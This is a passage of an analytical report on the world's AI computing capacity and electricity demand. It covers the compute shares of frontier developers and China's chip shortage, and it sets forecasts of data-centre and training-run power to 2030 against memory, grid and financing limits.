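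Companies can use enormous amounts of compute without trying to build AGI. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months:

| User at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of operational compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
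| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory | about 2.4 million | about 15% |
| Everyone else, and other uses at Google and Meta | about 10 million | about 60% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30% of the world's operational AI compute. The top of that range assumes that chips take six months to install, so only 12 million H100-equivalents would be running. With Google and Meta included, the five developers probably used less than half, although the figures for those two are little more than informed guesses.

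Specialised AI accounts for part of the remaining 60%, which also includes smaller developers of language models, businesses that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and Google's cloud customers. Recommenders are probably the largest specialised use. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and outside analysts thought it split this roughly evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025. Half of Meta's share would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI used for everything. At Colossus 1's ratio of 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt, those chips would need 1.1 GW of IT power.

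Meta shifted its priorities towards frontier AI in late 2025, so the figure for recommenders may have been lower by December. Google's figure is harder to estimate. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind, recommenders and other internal uses share the other half in unknown proportions.

These totals include running the recommenders as well as training them. Even a modest model needs many chips if it chooses posts and advertisements for billions of people all day. Meta's recommenders are good evidence against the claim that AGI-oriented companies use most AI compute, but they don't show that training a recommender takes nearly as much compute as training a frontier model.

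The frontier developers' totals include compute used to serve customers. If the five developers used 40% of the world's AI compute and half of that went to research, developing frontier models took only about a fifth of the world total.

Leading AI developers' share of the world's computing capacity could rise. OpenAI's capacity has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if these growth rates continued, two leading developers with a combined 20% share would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Much of the added compute could still go to chatbots and coding agents rather than the pursuit of AGI.

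### Specialised models often depend on general ones

The compute used to train a specialised model can be misleadingly low if someone else has already done most of the training. The IEA describes how advances in generative AI help self-driving vehicles recognise that a child may follow a football that rolls into the street. Learning this from driving data alone would require recordings of many such rare events, whereas a broadly trained model may already have learned it.

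This dependence is easy to quantify for distillation. Epoch AI reports that around 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Generating them with R1 would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them would take about 8 × 10²⁰. The total is less than a three-thousandth of the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1, but it excludes the compute used to pretrain the Qwen2.5 model that is then trained on these tokens.

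One way to count inherited compute is to divide it among everyone who uses it:

compute per product = compute for adaptation + (compute for the general model ÷ number of products)

If 1,000 products used R1, each one's share of R1's training would be 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about four times the compute used for the distillation. With 10,000 products, the share would be less than half the distillation compute. Reuse on this scale is plausible for popular open-weight models. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, according to *China is running multiple AI races*. But nobody knows in advance how many products will use a model, and someone has to complete all of the general training before the first product can exist.

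Specialised models can still need far less compute than frontier models when their inherited training is counted in full. The roughly 100-fold gap between robot models and frontier models already includes that training, but not the training of any teacher models. The gap closes only if a specialised product needs a frontier model, either as a component or as a teacher.

Distillation has limits as well. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep all of its teacher's abilities. The evidence is patchy. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, but small models are often worse at recalling facts.

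Developers of specialised AI also depend on other companies' willingness to share. They can't download a model its owner keeps private or distil one the owner doesn't let them use. If the leading companies restricted access to their best models, others would have to do more of the general training themselves or settle for weaker abilities.

### Part of the gap is the price of being first

The compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls over time. Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 evaluations of how well language models predicted text, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months. The formula is:

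compute needed later = original compute × 2^(−months ÷ 8)

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At this rate, matching it three years later would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 23 times less. The study's 95% range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives anything from 3 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing at least fourfold a year, while the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. The ratio between the two therefore grows by a factor of about 11 every year (4 × 2.8). Comparing this year's frontier model with a product that needs only the abilities of a three-year-old model mixes the effect of generality with the effect of how advanced the models are. A general-purpose model trained with current methods to match the three-year-old model would also need little compute to train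 by frontier standards.

However, the eight-month figure may not apply to small specialised models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better algorithms save much less compute in small training runs. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving could be only 20-fold, whereas halving the compute needed every eight months from 2012 to 2023 would give a saving of about 90,000-fold.

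The same paper attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Progress that depends on a few large steps can't be relied on to continue at a steady pace, and improvements in predicting text may not carry over to driving or folding laundry.

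Developers that follow a leader can also need less compute than the trend suggests. Several built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took a tenth of the compute in its speculative guess for o1. If the compute required halves every eight months, a tenfold reduction would take more than two years. The guess for o1 may be wrong, but a follower also already knows that the approach works.

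Developing frontier models is still expensive. A developer trying to build AGI can't wait for someone else to reduce the cost of abilities that no model has yet, so the expense of going first is part of pursuing AGI. But that expense is much weaker evidence that general ability will always take this much compute.

### American AGI and Chinese applications

People often contrast an American race to AGI with a Chinese focus on using AI. If the contrast is accurate, China might show that a country can get most of AI's practical benefits with much less compute.

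The IEA describes China's strategy as combining efficient use of compute, open-source models, and applications across the economy. It concludes that China does not see the AI race as a race to build the best model or reach AGI, and cites the main focus of the models that Chinese developers have registered with the telecoms regulator. But the number of models is a poor measure of compute, because one large general-purpose model can use more compute than hundreds of small industrial ones.

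The IEA cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution for its conclusion about the race, but Chan's own account is more qualified. In *China is running multiple AI races*, he writes that Chinese companies are also rushing to build world-class general-purpose models, and he names DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. Chan (2026) was firmer about the government, telling a US House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

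Official documents give some support to both sides. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions paths to AGI and calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific models in parallel. Zilan Qian, who describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", argues in ChinaTalk that the plan treats AGI as distinct from general-purpose large models, so the term can no longer be dismissed as a loose translation. Yet the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the government's 2026 AI agenda still puts concrete deployment targets first.

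Qian also warns against judging companies by what they say about AGI. MiniMax is seen in China as a purely commercial company, but in February 2026 it reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American developers describe similar work as a step towards AI that improves itself. A company needs the same chips for this work whether it wants to save money, build AGI or both.

The contrast therefore describes government priorities reasonably well, but it fits the leading Chinese developers much less well because several of them are trying to build frontier models with less compute.

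### Choice or chip shortage

China's low compute would support the claim only if its developers had chosen to use little. One of the country's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, shows how far behind they are. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000–141,000), based on satellite images and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site by compute. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers the share to 5.5%.

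The gap in power is smaller:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 18 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW | 7 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |

Horinger gets less than half as much compute from each megawatt because Huawei's chips are less efficient. A country can therefore have much less compute without using proportionally less electricity.

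Comparing the largest sites is a poor way to compare countries, since China could have many medium-sized ones and its companies also rent chips abroad. But Horinger doesn't appear to be unusually small for China, as Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or exceed it. One of them, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, which ByteDance may be using.

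Reports of larger projects need careful reading. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that Z.ai has finished a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. The company reportedly runs several clusters of 10,000 chips. If the chips resemble those at Horinger, each cluster would need only about 15 MW, so several would use a small fraction of a gigawatt. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Under Epoch AI's assumptions for the same chip at Horinger, that would add about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly equal to Horinger's compute.

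These plans suggest that Chinese developers want more compute than they have. US export controls stop them from buying Nvidia's best chips and limit Huawei's ability to make substitutes. Somala and Bye (2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. A major obstacle is the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use. Huawei has also shelved the international launch of its AI chips because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If Chinese companies were content with little compute, Huawei would probably have chips to spare.

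Beijing's own choices also limit China's computing power. After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect China's chip industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Each H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 sites like Horinger. But Beijing's decision was about who makes the chips, so it isn't evidence that Chinese developers want fewer of them.

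American Affairs argues that Americans should consider whether China's emphasis on open-source models and applications is a sincere choice rather than a second-best option. It may well be sincere, since China has a huge manufacturing industry and a shrinking workforce. Qian suggests that China's chip shortage and its researchers' beliefs about AGI have reinforced each other, because researchers with few chips have a strong incentive to favour theories in which chips matter less. If so, even sincere statements that China needs less compute are partly a result of the shortage.

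The evidence so far suggests that chip restrictions explain most of the difference in the amount of compute, while policy has more influence on how China uses the compute it has. The best test of this would be to see what Chinese developers did with unlimited access to chips.

### Wide adoption would need many chips too

The IEA sees applications as China's particular focus. A strategy based on applications may need less compute for training, but successful applications need compute every time someone uses them.

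If 100 million office workers each gave an AI agent ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, and each task took 100 Wh, the agents would use 25 TWh a year. That is about 80 times the estimate for training Grok 4 and a fifth of what all Chinese data centres used in 2025. At 10 Wh per task, the total would still be eight times the Grok 4 estimate. These figures could more than double if the data centres used chips as inefficient as Horinger's.

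The number of chips needed depends on when people work. 25 TWh spread evenly over the year is an average of 2.9 GW. If all the tasks ran during a ten-hour working day, the data centres would draw 10 GW, a third of the power that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need. Developers could use the idle chips at night for experiments or for tasks that can wait until morning.

Some kinds of adoption would take much less compute. A model that adjusts the heating in one factory may run on an ordinary computer. Chan's commentary notes that Chinese developers store model parameters in fewer bits, which could allow some models to run on personal devices. Foreign companies that download Chinese models have to find their own chips, so use abroad doesn't add to China's compute needs in the same way as use at home.

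In a country short of chips, AI adoption and frontier research compete for the same supply. A Chinese developer whose coding agent becomes popular has to buy more chips, turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. Revenue from the agent makes buying more chips the obvious choice, but only if a supplier can sell them.

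## Forecasts of power demand to 2030

The IEA forecasts that the world's data centres will use 950–1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. Power demand from the largest training runs could grow much faster. Epoch AI and EPRI project that a single run will draw 4–16 GW by 2030, compared with about 150 MW for Grok 3 in early 2025. The lower figure looks achievable, but 16 GW is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast and would require hardware costing well over half a trillion dollars.

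### How large training runs could get

The projection starts from a trend line for the peak power of the largest runs. EPRI's white paper puts this line at about 80 MW at the start of 2025 and multiplies it by 2.2 to 2.9 for each of the next five years:

80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW

80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW

The paper's main text rounds the starting point to 100 MW, which would give 5–21 GW. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW would give 8–31 GW. A trend line is a more cautious starting point, since one unusually large run could otherwise distort the forecast.

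Power demand for training has historically grown 2.2-fold a year. EPRI gets the higher rates by dividing growth in compute by growth in chip efficiency and run length. It assumes that each year compute grows 3.6- to 4.9-fold, efficiency 33–52% and run length 10–20%. In random combinations drawn from these ranges, the median growth in power demand was 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of results fell between 2.2- and 2.9-fold.

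Much depends on the assumption about run length, because runs have been lengthening by 26–50% a year and EPRI expects this to slow. The next table keeps compute growth at 4.2-fold and efficiency growth at 42%, near the middle of EPRI's ranges, and starts from 80 MW and a 100-day run:

| Yearly growth in run length | Length in 2030 | Peak power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 18 GW |
| 10% | 161 days | 11 GW |
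| 15% | 201 days | 9 GW |
| 20% | 249 days | 7 GW |
| 26% | 318 days | 6 GW |
| 50% | 759 days | 2.4 GW |

Energy use is the same in every row, about 33 TWh if the average power draw is three-quarters of the peak. That is roughly 100 times the estimate for Grok 4.

The last row is unrealistic. EPRI cites a 2022 study that found training runs shouldn't last longer than 14–15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time. Developers also want to release models often. The longest run EPRI found among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

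However, Epoch AI warns that a limit on run length could slow the growth of compute instead of leading to larger clusters. If power kept growing 2.2-fold a year and efficiency 42% a year, but run length stopped growing, compute would grow about threefold a year, and the largest run would draw 4 GW in 2030 rather than 18 GW.

The compute assumption matters even more. If run length grows by 15% a year, 3.6-fold compute growth gives 4 GW and 4.9-fold growth gives nearly 20 GW. The efficiency range has a smaller effect, giving 12 GW at 33% and 6 GW at 52%. The 52% figure assumes that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles efficiency over five years, but EPRI cautions that developers may not get the full doubling.

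The size of the largest data centres provides a partial check on the forecast for training runs. Colossus 2 has about 1.25 GW of IT power. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 16 GW at the start of 2030. If it doubled only every 20 months, as Epoch AI's list of planned sites suggests, it would reach 4.5 GW. This happens to be almost the same range as the forecast, but a training run would have to fill the whole site to use that much power.

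### The IEA's four cases

The IEA forecasts total consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship. Its April 2026 report has four cases:

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Strong demand, limited by supply | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and bottlenecks ease | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as Base, but leaner models and more computing outside data centres | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
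| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local constraints | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The IEA's highest case is only 21% above its lowest in 2030, but 74% above it in 2035. The agency thinks equipment shortages will restrain growth for the next few years, however strong demand is. In its 2025 report, the highest case, Lift-Off, had consumption tripling to roughly 1,250 TWh by 2030. The IEA has since cut its highest case by about a fifth and left the central one almost unchanged.

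The range for 2030 may be too narrow. Growth slows in all four cases, but data-centre consumption rose by 17% in 2025, and another five years at that rate would take it to 1,060 TWh, above even the Lift-Off case.

The slowdown is sharper for AI-focused data centres. In the Base Case, their consumption rises from about 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030, or 25% a year, compared with growth of 50% in 2025. If 50% growth continued through 2026 and 2027, consumption would reach about 350 TWh, and growth would then have to fall to 10% a year to match the forecast. Shortages of memory or power equipment could cause this, but the change would be abrupt.

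The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, also projects that data centre consumption will double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gives the total as 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, with about three-quarters of the increase from AI. If the categories are the same as in April, AI-focused consumption would be around 540 TWh. The new total is close to April's Lift-Off case. It is 55 TWh above the Base Case, although part of that difference could be rounding.

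### Why one run can grow faster than the total

Forecasts that training runs will grow by a factor of 2.2–2.9 a year and that data-centre consumption will grow by 14% a year can both be correct. The largest run in early 2025 used only about 1% of the world's AI capacity, so training runs could grow quickly by taking a larger share. The IEA's total also includes ordinary computing, which made up about two-thirds of consumption in 2025 and grows by only 8% a year in the Base Case.

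A single training run's share of AI power capacity can't grow indefinitely. The 465 TWh forecast for AI in 2030 is an average of 53 GW, which implies 66–88 GW of capacity at the typical load factor of 60–80%. A 4 GW run would use about 5% of that capacity, and a 16 GW run about 20%.

Other developers will be training models too. EPRI cites a forecast that all the training runs of 2030 together could use five times as much compute as the largest one. If the largest lasts 200 days and averages three-quarters of its peak power, the totals are:

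| Peak power of the largest run | Its energy | All training runs, at five times as much | Share of 465 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 14 TWh | 72 TWh | 15% |
| 9 GW | 32 TWh | 162 TWh | 35% |
| 16 GW | 58 TWh | 288 TWh | 62% |

Final training runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. In the scenario in the table's last row, they would use most of the world's AI electricity, leaving just over a third for experiments and all use of AI. So if 16 GW is right, the IEA's forecast is probably much too low. The two forecasts are far more consistent at 4 GW.

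### Memory, turbines and grid connections

High-bandwidth memory may be the tightest limit until late 2027. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. According to the IEA, memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months of supply to three weeks. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation.

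Analysts estimate that memory supply can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. A 16 GW training run would need about 13 GW of computing equipment, or half a year's global output. The limit may ease well before 2030, since manufacturers are building factories quickly.

Shortages of equipment and grid connections could take its place. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines, and a grid connection can take five to ten years. Some American developers plan to generate their own power from gas, but the IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, so they would need even more of the scarce turbines. Only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building by April 2026.

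Chipmakers also depend on helium to cool their equipment, and the 2026 conflict in the Middle East cut off about a third of the world's supply, at least temporarily. They kept production going by using stocks and turning to other suppliers. A forecast based on planned shipments can't account for every interruption of this kind.

### The Texas connection queue

Lists of planned projects suggest much higher demand than the IEA forecasts. By December 2024, large customers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for 63 GW of connections, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue reached 130 GW by April 2025 and over 230 GW by January 2026, compared with a record demand of 85 GW on the Texas grid.

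If data centres still made up three-quarters of the Texas queue, their requests totalled over 170 GW. The IEA expects the capacity of all US data centres to grow by 48 GW between 2025 and 2030. Filling the Texas requests alone would take nearly six years of global AI server production at the maximum rate that memory supply allows.

The queue grew so large partly because applying for a connection costs far less than building a data centre. Developers may apply in several places before choosing one, and they often request larger connections than they need at first. Long waits probably lengthen the queue further, because anyone who might need power in five years has a reason to apply now. Many of the Texas projects were at an early stage, and the IEA expects only a limited, uncertain share of such projects to go ahead.

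A long queue is evidence that companies are looking for a lot of power. But the queue grew more than 3.5-fold in about a year, while US data centre capacity grew by about a quarter in 2025. Several grid operators now want larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should make their queues a better guide to demand.

### Hardware costs and financing

Advanced AI data centres cost $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips, according to the IEA. That is five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. xAI's Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion for 150 MW, or $47,000 per kilowatt. At these prices, 4 GW would cost $160–200 billion and 16 GW $640–800 billion. The owner could use the hardware for other work after the training run, but would have to finance all of it first.

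The large cloud companies and newer firms that rent out AI chips planned to invest about $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The largest companies would need almost all the cash their businesses generate to do this, so they have turned to lenders. AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025.

This makes the forecasts more sensitive to financial markets. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). An earlier fall, between October 2025 and February 2026, erased nearly all of the newer chip-rental firms' share gains from the previous months, yet the industry still planned its 75% increase. But companies now rely more on borrowing, so another fall could do more damage. Because data centres take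 years to plan and build, much of the effect would probably appear in 2028 or later.

OpenAI and Anthropic also can't keep expanding faster than the AI industry forever. Epoch AI calculates that once their growth has to match the industry's, quadrupling their compute every year would require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year. Investment would grow from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or 7–8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

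Growth in training compute could slow before 2030. If it fell from 4.2-fold to threefold a year at the start of 2028, the largest training run would draw about 4.6 GW in 2030 instead of the forecast 9 GW. Progress could continue even if spending stayed constant, because developers would keep adding chips and each generation would be more efficient.

### Spreading a run over several sites

A local power shortage need not limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable would link the sites.

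Every site would keep a copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data. It would work out how its part of the data should change the model's parameters, and the sites would then combine their results and make the same update everywhere. The difficulty is doing this quickly enough:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
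| Time per update | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Signal delay | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 0.024 seconds |
| Sending the updates | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6 quadrillion bits per second | 0.19 seconds |

The sites would spend about 0.22 seconds exchanging results for every 4.8 seconds of computing. In the worst case, with all the chips idle during the exchange, the run would take about five days longer. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

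This run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4's training. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as the hardest case because reinforcement learning and synthetic data would be easier to spread out.

Nobody has trained a model across multiple sites at anything like 10 GW. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. A network of 23 sites would have more points of failure and need permits in many states, and the power plants in the design might not be able to spare that much capacity. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites and to split up runs only when they can't get enough power in one place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) suggests that a 10 GW run could also be split across ten sites of 1 GW each.

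By this calculation, grid connections appear to be a weaker limit on the largest runs than they first seemed. But splitting a run does not relieve a shortage of memory or money, because the developer still needs the same number of chips.

### How recent forecasts have done

Several forecasts from the past few years are old enough to check. EPRI's white paper collected some of them, including one by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and one by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence.

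| Forecast | Expected | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, May 2024, US data centres | Growth of up to 15% a year | 21% a year from 2023 to 2025 |
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024, US data centres | Growth of 13–27% a year | 21% a year from 2023 to 2025 |
| IEA, April 2025, all data centres | Growth of about 15% a year to 2030 | 17% in 2025 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, 2025, AI investment | $371 billion in 2025, rising to $525 billion in 2032 | About $715 billion planned for 2026 |
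| EPRI, August 2025, largest AI data centres | 1 GW or more in 2026–2027 | Passed 1 GW around March 2026 |

Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast was the furthest off. The investment figures don't cover exactly the same companies and spending, but that can't explain such a large difference. EPRI's 2024 forecast was also too low. According to the white paper, that forecast came out before much of the evidence on AI adoption and investment.

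The IEA's forecast looks accurate, but the test is weak. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* estimates growth of 17%, using methods similar to those behind the forecast. If the agency is wrong about how heavily servers are used, both numbers could be wrong in the same way. One or two years of a boom also can't show whether a forecast for 2030 is right, since forecasts of fast growth will look accurate until the boom ends.

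In August 2025, EPRI assumed that total AI capacity worldwide was 10 GW and projected that it would grow by 60–70% a year to over 100 GW by 2030. Epoch AI now estimates that capacity reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. EPRI's starting figure relied partly on chip sales up to mid-2024, so the gap probably reflects older data as well as a different method. From 30 GW, capacity would need to grow by only 35% a year to reach 100 GW by the start of 2030.

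The forecast for training runs is the hardest to check. It implies that the largest run should draw roughly 390–670 MW by the start of 2027. Several data centres are now big enough for that, but no developer has published the power use of such a run. The next milestone is 1–2 GW by 2028, which outsiders can check only if developers disclose more than they do now.
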